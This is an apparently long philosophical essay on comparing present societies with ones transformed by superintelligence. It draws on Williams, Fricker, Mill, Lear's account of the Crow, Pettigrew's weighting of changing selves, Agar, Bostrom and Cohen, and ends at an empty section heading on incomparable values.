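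Fricker also doubts that the possibility of conversion matters at all. Whether a group could adopt an outlook depends partly on whether enough other people would join in and whether existing institutions leave room for it. Such accidents seem irrelevant to whether the outlook is cruel. She thinks the exception for justice is arbitrary too, because many other moral concepts descend from older versions of themselves, and people could apply those to the past on the same grounds.

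According to Porto Macedo, the philosopher of law Heidi Hurd objects that Williams's view would let people judge only the outlooks they could imagine adopting, so they would have to say nothing about the ones that outrage them most. This is especially worrying for the future, since a society whose rulers bred minds to suffer for their amusement would escape criticism because no decent person could join it. Porto Macedo defends Williams by arguing that Hurd's objections assume a universal system of morality, which Williams rejects. Williams could also call the society that bred suffering minds unjust, but he would then depend heavily on the exception that Fricker thinks arbitrary.

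Other readers of Williams have explained the distinction differently. Heysse's *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices* (2010) argues against the relativism of distance, but suggests that confrontations between living cultures are real because their members have to share a shrinking planet, whether or not either side could adopt the other's outlook. This accounts for the case of the Yemeni village. Gray's *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment* (2024) reinterprets what Williams meant by an outlook, and argues that Fricker's criticisms can be overcome. Whether people today share the Victorians' outlook depends on how the word is defined. They don't if changing their minds about a single matter, such as whether women may show their ankles, gives them a new outlook. But if an outlook is a large body of beliefs and attitudes, they still share much of it,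 including trust in science and horror of slavery.

In *Bernard Williams as a Philosopher of Ethical Freedom* (2020), Fricker reads Williams more sympathetically than she had before. On this reading, whether one society can judge another depends on whether a real or imagined conversation between them could help people decide how to live. People are already having such a conversation with every living culture they deal with, but some past societies are too distant to take part even in imagination. This version suits the future better than the test of conversion does. People today can't talk to the inhabitants of 2100, but they can ask what those inhabitants might say in defence of their lives, and change their plans if the defence is poor. They can do this only as far as they can imagine that society.

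Fricker herself accepts relativism only about blame. She describes a schoolmaster who caned boys a few decades ago. He took no pleasure in it and did not deceive himself, and he thought it right because nearly everyone did. She says that what he did was bad, but that people now can only be disappointed in him, not blame him, because his place in history kept him from seeing why it was bad. By the same distinction, someone could say that the widow's society is worse for having lost the idea of mourning, without thinking less of the widow.

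### Louis XIV looks over a shoulder

A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anybody believes about them. On this view, distance between societies affects people's evidence but not the truth. It is hard to find out how a samurai's servants felt about their lives, and harder still to find out how anybody will feel in 2100. But Kyoto had a definite number of people on any given day in 1400, even though nobody counted them. Similarly, a realist does not conclude from a lack of evidence that there is no answer about which society is better.

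The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Williams quotes, holds that anyone who reads about a caste society has to ask whether its inequalities were justified. Nagel also says that to reason is to think in ways that anyone looking over one's shoulder ought to recognise as correct. Williams imagines Louis XIV looking over Nagel's shoulder. The king would not recognise liberal conclusions as correct, and it is unclear that he ought to have done so in his own world. If reason leads everyone to those conclusions, moral realists have to explain why so few people in history reached them. Historians of science can often explain a past error by what people were then able to observe. Williams thinks realists need a similar explanation of past moral errors and do not have one.

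The interests that a belief served can partly explain why people held it. Lords gained from the belief that God had ranked everybody, and they had the means to spread it. Williams takes seriously the suspicion that such beliefs took hold for this reason, and says that it helps to keep questions about the justice of past societies alive. It is less clear that interests explain the belief of a samurai who killed himself for honour, since it led to his death, though it may have served his lord.

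The dispute makes less difference to decisions about superintelligence than one might expect. Williams says that only people convinced their values were objective could be confident in trying to make later generations share them. But a realist can believe that moral truths exist and still think that people in 2026 have probably missed many of them, which is a good reason not to impose present values on anyone.

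Realists and relativists would differ more about a superintelligence that reached new moral conclusions and persuaded everyone to accept them. A realist could hope that it had discovered moral truths. For Williams, much would depend on how people had come to agree. He imagines Martians who threaten to destroy the Earth unless human beings settle on one form of ethical life, and who supply technology to help. After a couple of generations people might well agree, but their agreement would count for nothing if the Martians still had to frighten them, stop them reflecting or supply a myth. If people went on living in the same way without any of that, stably and reflectively, they would have a satisfactory way of life, though perhaps not the only one. The same test makes sense for a superintelligence, but it would be harder to carry out, because a system that had shaped everyone's beliefs might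 also have shaped their idea of what reflection is.

### Ketches and yawls

Some people suspect that minds after superintelligence would be so foreign that human concepts could not capture any part of their outlook. The philosopher Donald Davidson, in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), argues that nobody could ever have grounds for saying this. In outline:

1. If two groups have wholly different systems of concepts, nobody can translate the language of one into the language of the other.
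2. People can tell that a creature is speaking a language only by interpreting some of what it says.
3. To interpret it, they have to assume that it is right about most ordinary things.
4. So if they could not interpret it at all, they would have no grounds for thinking that it was speaking, and none for crediting it with a foreign system of concepts.

Davidson illustrates the third step with two friends watching boats. A ketch and a yawl both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. A ketch sails past, and one friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If the speaker has good eyesight and a clear view, his friend will probably conclude that he uses the word "yawl" differently, not that he has mistaken the boat. The friend can work this out only by assuming that they both see roughly the same thing. Davidson also observes that the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who thought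 the Hopi language contained a radically different picture of the world, explained the difference in English.

Davidson's argument does little damage to Williams's position. In a notional confrontation people know about both outlooks, so they must already have interpreted the foreign one, as historians have interpreted the samurai's. They just cannot live by it. But the argument does undermine a more extreme claim about the future. If the machines of 2100 exchanged signals that nobody could even partly interpret, people would have no basis for saying that the machines had values at all, let alone strange and wonderful ones.

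Nagel objects that there could still be something to understand. People who kept the mental age of nine all their lives would never grasp the general theory of relativity, and they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to grasp. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reality is limited to what humans can conceive. But nine-year-olds can talk to physicists about most things, so Nagel's example is one of partial understanding. Partial understanding is also more likely with superintelligence, since today's AI systems learned largely from human writing. A child who cannot follow a physicist's theory can still notice that the physicist is unkind. But the child could not judge whether the physicist was right to give up a comfortable job to work on the theory, because that depends on what the theory is worth.

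### People who had lived in both

John Stuart Mill thought that people who know only one side of a comparison should defer to those who know both. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argues that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, whether or not they feel morally obliged to. If they disagree, the majority decides. He extends the idea to whole ways of existing, and says that Socrates is a better judge than a fool of which of their lives is better, because the fool knows only his own side.

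Experience teaches some things that no description can, so people who have lived in two societies seem well placed to compare them, and history contains such people. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Native Americans captured many colonists and adopted some of them. The historian James Axtell's 1975 article "The White Indians of Colonial America" reports that many of those adopted refused to go home. In 1764 Colonel Henry Bouquet marched into the Ohio country and made the Delawares and Shawnees surrender about 200 captives. The Shawnees had to tie some of them up to bring them in, and several women later ran back. Benjamin Franklin had noticed the same thing a decade earlier, and he added that Native children brought up among colonists also returned to their own people when they could.

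Axtell thinks the captives who stayed found a strong sense of community, a great deal of love, and unusual integrity. He points out that the colonists honoured these values too, but lived up to them less well. If he is right, the captives could judge their new society to be better using values they had learned at home. This suggests that even people with very different outlooks may share enough values to make some comparisons.

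But the evidence is a poor substitute for the kind of vote Mill wanted. Captors often killed or exchanged adult men, and tended to adopt women and children. Most of those who stayed had arrived young, so they knew little of adult life among the colonists. In a 1980 study, Alden Vaughan and Daniel Richter traced the captives taken from New England and found that only a small minority had stayed with Native captors for good. A majority of all the captives might therefore favour the colonies, while a majority of those adopted young might favour Native life. The captives who went home were also much more likely to publish their stories.

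The two groups of migrants did not have equal chances of being accepted either. A Native family that adopted a captive usually treated the newcomer as a full relative, often in place of someone who had died, whereas colonists seldom treated a Native child as an equal. The migrants' choices are also hard to read as judgments of the two societies. Raiders took Mary Jemison from her home in Pennsylvania in the 1750s, when she was a girl, and she later had several chances to leave the Senecas. One reason she gave for staying was that her white relatives might despise her Seneca children. That would have been a good reason to stay even if she had thought colonial society was better.

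Mill discounts the judgment of people who choose lower pleasures over higher ones. He says that the capacity for nobler feelings is a tender plant, and that these people have often lost the ability to enjoy the higher pleasures. A colonial minister could have said the same about the captives who stayed, and a Seneca grandmother could have said it about those who left. Without an independent way to tell who has lost a capacity and who has gained one, each society can disqualify the people who preferred the other.

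### "After this nothing happened"

The Crow people lived in two very different ways in their Montana homeland. They had hunted buffalo and fought the Sioux, but by the mid-1880s the herds had gone, the US government had ended wars between tribes, and the Crow were living on a reservation. In old age, their chief Plenty Coups told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman, but would say little about the years since the buffalo went away. "After this nothing happened," he said. Yet during those years he had farmed, travelled to Washington and defended Crow land against politicians who wanted to open it to settlers.

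In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear offers an interpretation of Plenty Coups's remark, without claiming to know that Plenty Coups meant it that way. A Crow warrior might plant a decorated stick in the ground during battle and refuse to retreat beyond it. After the fighting ended, a man could still plant a stick, but nothing he did would count as holding his ground or failing to. Hunting and war had also given ordinary acts much of their meaning. Cooking a meal, for example, no longer meant preparing people for a hunt or a battle. On Lear's reading, nothing happened because the Crow had lost the concepts they had used to recognise anything as an important event.

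Plenty Coups seems to meet Mill's requirement, since he had lived each way of life for decades. But if Lear is right, he could not weigh the two lives as Mill imagines, because his standards for judging a Crow life came from the first and did not apply to the second. Someone can have every experience a new society offers without seeing the point of it. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman of about Plenty Coups's age, told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

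The Crow came to the second life through hunger, disease, confinement and the loss of most of their land, so they did not try it under fair conditions. Their grief is strong evidence about conquest but much weaker evidence about whether farming and schools could make a good life. If superintelligence left people rich but took away their say in what happened, those who remembered the old world might likewise condemn the new one for how it had arrived.

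The Crow case also counts against Williams. Within one lifetime, the old Crow outlook stopped being a real option, as the samurai outlook has for everyone. By Williams's test, Plenty Coups's confrontation with his own youth had become notional, so he should have had nothing to say about whether that life was good. But his judgement of it mattered, because it was how he understood what his people had lost and what they might still save.

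Plenty Coups also had to think about a future he could not describe. As a boy he had dreamed that a storm blew down every tree in a forest but one, the home of the chickadee, a small bird that learns by listening. The elders took this to mean that white people would overrun the country and that the Crow might keep their land if they learned from what happened to others. Plenty Coups took from the dream what Lear calls "radical hope", the trust that some good life would be possible for the Crow, although he did not yet have the concepts to say what it would be. This hope let him act, and the Crow kept part of their land. But it gave him no basis for judging whether the new life would be better or worse than the old one.

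Only people who lived through the arrival of superintelligence would have experienced both worlds, and like Plenty Coups, they would have formed their standards in the first. Their grandchildren would know only the second. A superintelligence might claim to be a better judge, as Socrates is a better judge than the fool, because it would know its own kind of existence and a great deal about the human kind. But like historians studying the samurai, it would know human life mainly from what people had written and recorded.

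## Should present or future values set the standard?

Suppose a government in 2026 must decide whether to allow a superintelligence that would probably transform society within twenty years. Most voters expect to dislike the result, because they value work, privacy and being needed. They also have good reason to think that people living in the new society would love it and would pity the voters of 2026. Even if everyone has the facts right, the government still has to decide whose values to use. There are four main candidates:

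1. the values people hold now
2. the values that members of the future society would hold
3. the values people would hold after ideal reflection, with full information and no errors of reasoning
4. values that are correct whatever anyone thinks

A society in which children survive would probably rank above one in which many die by all four standards, but the standards can produce different rankings of whole societies. Leeds is a poor sort of place by the villager's own values, because so few people there pray, but much better than his village by the values of Leeds. Nobody knows what he would think after ideal reflection, and which place is better by the correct values may depend partly on whether there is a God.

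### The values people already have

The best argument for using present values is that people have no others to act on, a claim Blackford (2021) finds plausible in *Destiny and Desire*, an essay on enhancing human beings. Telling the voters that people in 2046 will value something else gives them a reason to act only if they already care what those people will value. Most voters do care, at least a little. Blackford points out that present values include some openness to change, even in the values themselves. Children, for example, generally want to grow up, though they may sense that adults care about different things.

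The past poses a problem for judging the future by present values. Blackford says that if our ancestors had been better at prediction, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos and of many old reasons for going to war. By their own values, they would have been right to do so. Anyone who wants to judge 2046 by the values of 2026 has to explain why people in 1826 were not entitled to judge 2026 by theirs. Replying that present values are better than those of 1826 appeals to a standard other than present values. Openness to change is only a partial answer, because many people in 1826 were open to moral improvement and would still have described much of what followed as decay.

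### Approval made to order

The case for future values is that the people who hold them will have to live in the new society. If you are thinking of emigrating and know that emigrants tend to take on the values of their new country, it would be odd to ignore the values you will have for the next forty years.

Suppose a superintelligence designs a population of miners who want nothing except to dig. They work until they die at thirty, and they sincerely approve of every minute. By their values, their society is superb. If their approval were enough to make it good, any ruler who could redesign minds could create a good society by changing people's desires to fit their conditions, which might be much easier than satisfying the desires they already had.

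Nudges, which are policies that steer people's choices without forbidding anything, raise a milder version of this problem. One test of a nudge is whether people judge it legitimate afterwards. Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decisions that change the decision-maker, discusses a worry that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised about this test. If a nudge leads people into an experience that changes their values, they may approve of the nudge only because of that change.

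Future values can also fail to settle a choice. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the book will fall short of them and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them and wish she had written it. Similarly, a society might come to long for work if it automated all of it, and for leisure if it refused to.

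In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) discusses the same problem for someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. He concludes that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what you ought to do for your own sake. One could therefore compare possible societies solely by how content each would be with its own way of life. That helps with Cheragh's problem, but it might rank the miners above everyone else.

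### What people would value if they knew more

Ideal reflection seems to avoid both difficulties. It corrects people's ignorance, so it could have freed the people of 1826 from some of their prejudices. But it also starts from what they already care about. The philosopher David Lewis held, roughly, that something is a value for you if you would value it once you were fully acquainted with it. On this view, Bach's Mass in B Minor may already be a value for a music lover who has never heard it.

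Bostrom extends this idea to minds that do not yet exist. He suggests that some of our present ideals may lie beyond what a human brain can experience. Posthumans, beings whose capacities far exceed those of any present human, might enjoy goods that are already values for us, although we cannot yet appreciate them. If so, people could welcome a very strange future without giving up their own values.

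Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* discusses an example that the philosopher Nicholas Agar gives in reply. Posthumans with a highly developed sense of smell might find the scent of dog excrement a fine pleasure. If we would love it too once fully acquainted with it, Bostrom's theory seems to imply that we value it now and have some reason to redesign our children to enjoy it. Agar thinks accepting posthuman values on these terms is like buying a house sight unseen.

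But full acquaintance with the smell would require a different nose and probably a different brain, so we would be asking what somebody else would like, which is close to judging by future values. A defender of ideal reflection could allow only changes that correct ignorance or bad reasoning, and exclude new tastes. But a transformative experience brings new knowledge and new tastes together, so excluding the new tastes may leave people ignorant of some of what they are judging.

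### Values nobody has to agree with

If some values are correct regardless of what anyone thinks, the miners can all be wrong about their society, and so can the voters. This is the main attraction of correct values. Korsgaard's distinction between what people value and what is valuable allows for a society to make moral progress, or to become morally worse without noticing.

The correct values might have little to do with anything people care about. Blackford discusses Ted Chu's *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014), which treats peace, prosperity and happiness as ultimately important only if they serve a larger cosmic purpose. Chu wants humanity to create autonomous "cosmic beings" that will carry evolution forward across the universe. If Chu were right, a government might have to replace its citizens with something they neither wanted nor understood. Blackford asks where such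 an obligation could come from, and doubts that it is coherent to say that goals bind people regardless of their desires.

A moral realist need not accept Chu's view. The correct values might be familiar ones, such as that suffering is bad, and most realists would say that Chu has picked the wrong ones. That is a fair reply, but realists must then rely on their present convictions, or the ones they expect to have after reflection, to judge which values are likely to be correct. Even if correct values exist, a government could act only on somebody's opinion of what they are.

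### Agar's case against radical enhancement

In *Good Philosophical Advice about Enhancement*, Agar says that advice about which enhancements are good for us should reflect what human beings typically value, and that by this standard there can be too much enhancement. In his books he accepts *moderate enhancement*, which improves important abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for human beings. He rejects *radical enhancement*, which improves them far beyond those levels. Running as fast as a champion sprinter would be moderate, and running as fast as a cheetah would be radical.

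In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) describes several losses that Agar fears. Radically enhanced people might find their earlier lives and achievements so dull that they hardly bothered to remember them, which would in effect kill their past selves. They might also claim a higher moral status than ordinary people and treat them as people now treat animals. Ordinary scientists might lose much of the pleasure of their work if enhanced colleagues made discoveries they could never understand. Sport might suffer too, since people enjoy human feats partly because they can relate to them.

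Agar argues that even if enhanced people got over all this and were glad they had changed, their gladness would prove as little as the enthusiasm of Paul's vampires, because a radical change also alters people's standards. Blackford adds that a country's citizens may likewise adopt a policy with consequences they would have hated to foresee, and later welcome those consequences because the policy has changed their standards.

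This is a good reason to distrust a satisfaction survey from 2046, but it applies equally to complaints. Cheragh's regret is poor evidence that writing the novel was a mistake, because writing it made her so hard to please. Later satisfaction can still count as evidence when something people valued beforehand explains it. If people in 2046 were glad because nobody they loved had dementia, the voters of 2026 could recognise that reason as one of their own, but they could discount satisfaction that came from a machine removing people's interest in others.

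### Blackford and Brennan answer Agar

Blackford doubts that Agar can rely on a rich set of values shared by the whole species. Nearly everywhere, people have valued their own society's security and loved their children, but beyond that their values differ a great deal. People may also commonly resent human limits, in which case human values would partly favour radical enhancement over staying human.

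Blackford also finds some of Agar's predictions speculative. Agar expects that people who did not age would become so afraid of accidental death that they would restrict their lives. The ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey shares this expectation and admits he is afraid of driving, but Blackford thinks this fear may be peculiar to de Grey. As people age, they gradually lose abilities they enjoyed when young, and Blackford finds it perverse to complain that stopping this decline would impoverish them.

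Still, Blackford agrees that radical enhancement differs from ordinary life-changing choices, because nobody has been through it. He compares it to an adventure, which could involve a whole society, rather than to training for a career. He therefore recommends moderate steps, with a chance to reassess after each one. As long as the worst outcomes are so hard to specify, he thinks the main advice must be to minimize how awful they would be by present values.

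Brennan develops the idea of small steps in more detail. One generation enhances itself moderately, and its abilities become normal. The next generation goes a little further, and so on, until people have abilities that we would call radical, although nobody has undergone a radical change. But somebody born late in the process might receive all the accumulated enhancements at once. Brennan would therefore apply some of them before birth or in early childhood. He would measure each person's abilities from the age of about two and allow only enhancements that were moderate relative to them.

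This largely answers the worry that enhanced people would lose touch with their own past, but it does less to show that the final result would be good. Each generation would approve the next step using values that the last step had shaped, so a long chain of approvals could end somewhere the first generation would have found appalling. Brennan's plan also takes many generations. At the pace superintelligence might set, the same people would have to live through many of the steps, and might barely have time to assess one before the next.

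### Keeping what is already there

The voters could also object to the new society without doubting that it would be better. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, rather than for the amount of value in it, and we can value it because of its special relation to us. Cohen also considers the idea that some things must be accepted as given, because people should not try to shape everything to suit themselves.

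People often have this attitude toward those they love. Few parents would exchange their daughter for another child, even if they accepted that the other child was slightly happier and kinder. Cohen thinks something similar applies to valuable things in general, so the voters could consistently say that the new society would be better and that they have a reason to keep their own. According to *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of a collection of Cohen's essays, the bias is not absolute. A large enough improvement could therefore outweigh it.

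Later philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge actions by their results can explain many of them by treating a thing's history as part of its value. A medieval cathedral has a value that a perfect new copy lacks, so demolishing it to build the copy would make the outcome worse. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts instead from people's attachment to things in their lives, even fairly ordinary ones, and the pain of losing them. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three further ways to justify the intuition and finds problems with two of them.

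The explanation matters for a decision about superintelligence. Suppose the new society would have no use for spoken language. If people's attachment to a language is the reason to keep it, that reason weakens once everyone who spoke it has died. If the language is valuable as the particular thing it is, there is a reason to keep it even when nobody would miss it.

Cohen's bias cannot show which society is better, though, because what it favors depends on which one already exists. Once the new society was established, it would have its own valuable things, and its members would have the same kind of reason to keep them. Each society could therefore be right not to trade places with the other. The bias also applies only to existing things that are valuable. In the villager's time, it would have been a reason to preserve the parish church but not serfdom.

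### Can an unknown good be a reason?

Vaccari thinks that the posthuman future gives people no reason to pursue it in the first place. His target is the argument that humanity should become posthuman because posthuman lives would be better. His reply runs roughly like this:

1. If people are to pursue posthumanity for its benefits, they need reasons that they can understand and endorse.
2. Posthumanity would be the combined result of countless choices by people with different values, and those values would themselves change along the way.
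3. So nobody can say what the result would be, or that it would be better.
4. Something unknown cannot be a reason.
5. So the supposed benefits of posthumanity give nobody a reason to pursue it.

Vaccari accepts that people can choose some things without experiencing them first. He says he could agree to try kite-surfing, for example, because he likes flying and taking risks. But knowing that posthumans would be cleverer or more perceptive is not enough to base the choice on, because greater abilities do not reliably make lives better. Parents might give their son a genius for mathematics, but he might prefer to drink beer and watch soap operas. In another example, which Vaccari borrows from Allen Buchanan and colleagues, a woman uses her exceptional understanding of other people's feelings to sell nonexistent property to pensioners.

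The fourth step is too strong. People often have good reason to pursue something whose details are unknown. A patient may join a drug trial, and a government may fund research without knowing what the scientists will discover. They know what kind of benefit they hope for and have some evidence about how likely it is. Vaccari's argument works much better against promises of goods that nobody can describe, because people then lack both that knowledge and that evidence.

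Vaccari argues that dread of an unknown posthuman future is no better a reason to reject enhancement than hope is to pursue it, and he thinks people should judge particular enhancements case by case. That would be hard with superintelligence, because one decision could bring thousands of changes at once. But some possible results, such as curing a disease or killing everyone, are easy enough to understand, and his argument gives no reason to ignore them.

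Holm (2016), in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future*, is similarly pessimistic, concluding that it is "close to impossible" to assess the ethical desirability of a posthuman future. He describes what transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond human limits, mean by a posthuman and how they expect people to become one. He then examines the problems that arise in judging whether, and to what extent, the resulting future would be good or desirable.

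Some of the difficulty comes from how much there is to assess. A future can be good for the people in it even if nobody ought to bring it about, for instance because the only way to reach it is to let everyone now alive die. If people become posthuman by copying their minds into computers, the verdict also depends on whether the copies are the same people, a question that doesn't arise with slow genetic change. Someone who wants a single verdict on "the posthuman future" has to settle all of this and choose a standard of value. It should be easier to say whether one kind of posthuman, reached by one route, would suffer less than people do now.

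### Bostrom's solved world

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is a useful test because it assumes that most practical problems are solved. People have peace and plenty, and AI does what they want and does it better than they could. Bostrom asks what people would then have left to live for.

In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two ways people might become redundant. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the jobs. Bostrom thinks people could cope by developing a culture of leisure, with more time for friends, nature, the arts and games. In *deep redundancy*, even private efforts lose their point. Nobody needs to exercise, because tiny robots condition people's bodies while they sleep, and nobody needs to study, because AI can edit new knowledge into the brain.

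Bostrom is fairly optimistic even about deep redundancy. He argues that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a shortage of meaning, and that AI could give people what he calls artificial purpose by setting them challenges designed to require their own efforts. On one leading theory, by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in such a world could not do. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough for a meaningful life.

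Hanson finds Bostrom's choice of familiar human values, such as pleasure, beauty, purpose and meaning, parochial. He complains that Bostrom has in mind people much like himself, "leftist academics in rich Western societies", and says little about honour, triumph over enemies or having countless descendants, which many people in other times and places would have wanted. Hanson compares this to an old Soviet hope that aliens, being intelligent, would be communists. He would rather know what the far more capable beings of the future would do than how someone like Bostrom might spend his time.

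The blogger Peter McCluskey, in a *Book review*, similarly thinks that Bostrom pays too much attention to the values of the people who currently debate utopia and AI. McCluskey thinks those values are mostly adaptations to recent conditions. He expects that his feelings about needing a purpose would change a great deal if he lived for millions of years.

These objections would be very damaging if Bostrom were predicting what people in a solved world would care about. But according to Hammerton, Bostrom gives two other reasons for writing the book. People may soon have to choose what kind of future they want, and extreme cases can help them find out what their values consist of. For both purposes, it makes sense to start from present values.

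Even so, Bostrom could have used a wider range of present values. McCluskey notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and that Bostrom mentions this only briefly. People who already live by such a view might find deep redundancy much less troubling, so a professor's fear of uselessness may not be universal even among people alive today.

Hammerton complains instead that Bostrom never explains how to weigh one good against another. If life in a solved world contained far more pleasure but somewhat less meaning, readers would still need to know how much pleasure makes up for the lost meaning. People with different values would presumably give different answers.

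### Seven elevenths

Pettigrew proposes valuing an outcome by a weighted average of the scores that a person's selves at different times give it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short summary of the theory, he suggests that a person is like a group whose members take turns to be in charge. The present self owes some consideration to future selves, because its decisions affect them, and perhaps to past selves whose sacrifices have benefited it. It is allowed to favour itself a little. Pettigrew says these duties do not fix exactly how much weight each self should get.

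He recognises that the problem also arises for societies that are trying to shape the far future. Suppose a society must choose between continuity, which keeps its way of life roughly as it is, and transformation by superintelligence. Imagine these scores:

| | Continuity | Transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | 70 | 30 |
| Later values | 20 | 90 |

Let w be the weight on present values, so that later values get 1 − w. The totals are

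continuity = 70w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 50w

transformation = 30w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 60w

Continuity scores higher than transformation if 20 + 50w is greater than 90 − 60w, which requires w to be more than 7/11, or about 64 percent. With equal weights, transformation scores 60 and continuity scores 45.

Including past values could change the result. Suppose earlier generations, who made sacrifices for the present way of life, would have scored continuity at 80 and transformation at 10. If their values get a fifth of the weight and present and later values get two fifths each, continuity wins 52 to 50.

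So far, the calculation has used the same later values whichever option the society chooses. But those values belong to people shaped by the transformation, and if it never happens, nobody may ever hold them. Pettigrew's own rule is to score each option by the values people would have if they chose it. In his main example, Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer, which she now scores at 3, and a conservation officer, which she scores at 5. Police work would change her values so that she scored it at 10, while conservation work would not change them. Ignoring her past values, she should choose conservation only if she gives her present values more than 5/7 of the weight.

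This rule makes a large difference in the case of the society. If continuity leaves people's values unchanged, later generations will also score it at 70, so its total is 70 whatever the weights. Transformation still gets 90 − 60w. Continuity now scores higher if w is more than 1/3, about half the weight it needed before. The rule fits Bykvist's view that it doesn't matter how people would have felt about a life they never led.

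Weighting alone does not solve the problem of the miners. If a superintelligence made people love the new society so much that they scored it at 1,000, present values would need about 96 percent of the weight to outweigh that score. To avoid this, one would have to cap the scores, or decide which values had been manufactured and give them less weight.

### Whose seventy?

The scores are also open to dispute. A score of 70 is supposed to show how strongly people value something, but averaging the scores of people with different values makes sense only if the scores are on the same scale. Pettigrew compares them to temperatures, and it makes no sense to average a Celsius temperature with a Fahrenheit one. It is hard to tell whether a future person's 90 represents a stronger preference than a present person's 70.

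How the later scores are scaled against the present ones can decide the outcome. If we halve the later scores, to 10 and 45, continuity wins the first calculation only if present values get more than 7/15 of the weight, instead of 7/11. If we double them, the threshold is 7/9. Under Pettigrew's rule, the zero point matters too. If the transformed society's 90 should have been 110, the weight needed for continuity rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

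Pettigrew considers several ways to put different people's values on one scale. One is to score each person's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. But then a man who imagines ever worse tortures raises the score of his lemon ice cream, although he doesn't want it any more than before. The method would also work badly across a cultural gap, since the later society might be able to imagine far better and far worse things than anyone can now.

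The economist John Harsanyi proposed another method: imagine being each person in turn and decide whom you would rather be. This may take more empathy than people have. Paul argues that we can't always imagine our own future selves well enough, let alone the members of an unfamiliar society.

A third method is to look for things that people value equally before and after the change. Aneri might say she likes chocolate ice cream exactly as much as she did before she joined the police. Pettigrew thinks this doesn't provide a fixed point, because she only gets the ice cream as part of a whole life, and she now values every life differently, depending on how much conformity it involves.

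Pettigrew's own solution is to compare differences. Aneri might judge that she likes life as a police officer with chocolate ice cream more than she used to, and that the increase equals the amount by which she used to prefer chocolate to vanilla in that life. Two judgements of this kind would be enough to put her earlier and later scores on one scale. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make them.

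It may be reasonable for Aneri, who can remember what she used to want, but it is much less reasonable for a society deciding about superintelligence. Nobody in 2026 has held the values of 2046, so nobody can yet say how much stronger or weaker the later preferences would be. People who lived through the change could try, but only after the society had chosen, and the choice would have changed them too.

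## Could two futures be too different to rank?

Agreeing on whose values to use does not guarantee that two futures can be ranked. Suppose the voters of 2026 agree to judge by their own values, and know exactly what society will be like in 2046 if they allow superintelligence. People will live long, healthy and cheerful lives, but machines will make every public decision. The voters care about both health and self-government. They might still be unable to say whether the new society would be better than their own, and the question might have no answer.

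### Five ways to lack a ranking

The followers of Pythagoras believed that whole numbers and their ratios could explain everything. Andersson and Herlitz recount in the essay collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022) that the Pythagoreans were dismayed to find that no such ratio relates the side of a square to its diagonal. The two lengths are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure, but the diagonal is still plainly longer. Societies can be incommensurable in a similar way. The villager would say his village is better without plague than with it, but would find it absurd to be asked how many times better.

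Other failures are more serious, because they leave people unable to say even which society is better. Philosophers distinguish several:

| Relation between two futures | What it means | Could more knowledge tell us which is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | No common scale measures both, though one may still be better | Sometimes, but not by how much |
| Incomparable | Neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison holds | No |
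| On a par | Neither is better and they are not equally good, but they are still comparable | No |
| Vaguely ranked | The word "better" is too imprecise to settle the matter | No |
| Unknown | One is better or they are equally good, but nobody knows which | Yes |

Not everyone uses the words this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, for example, calls two things incommensurable whenever neither is better and they are not equally good.

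The philosopher Ruth Chang, who proposed parity, points out that one thing is always better or worse than another in some respect. Paris may be better than Slough for a romantic weekend, but calling it better without saying for what makes little sense. So the villager could rank Leeds above his village on child deaths without ranking the two overall.

### The lawyer and the clarinettist

The usual argument that some things cannot be ranked starts from an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. Perhaps they are equally good. But then a slightly improved legal career, with a little more pay, say, would have to be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. Applied to the voters' problem, it runs:

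1. The society of 2046 is neither better nor worse than the present one.
2. The society of 2046 would be better if it also had slightly nicer coffee.
3. Even with nicer coffee, it would not be better than the present one.
4. If two things are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.
5. So the society of 2046 and the present one are not equally good.
6. So neither is better, and they are not equally good.

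The conclusion follows from the premises, and few people would deny the second or the fourth. But ignorance can make the first and third seem true when they are not. Suppose two large jars look about equally full of coins, and you can't tell which holds more. If you add a coin to the left jar, you still can't tell, but either one jar holds more or they hold the same number. People know so little about life after superintelligence that ignorance could also explain most failures to rank it.

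That is why philosophers prefer familiar examples. Andersson and Herlitz think that no amount of study or expert advice would settle whether music is a higher art than sculpture. Some philosophers reply that even there, people lack the relevant knowledge. Others, including Nebel, argue that the meaning of words like "better" rules out incomparability. One of any two people must be at least as tall as the other, and on this view goodness works the same way. The analogy is questionable because height has one dimension and the goodness of a society seems to have many.

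### A range of weights

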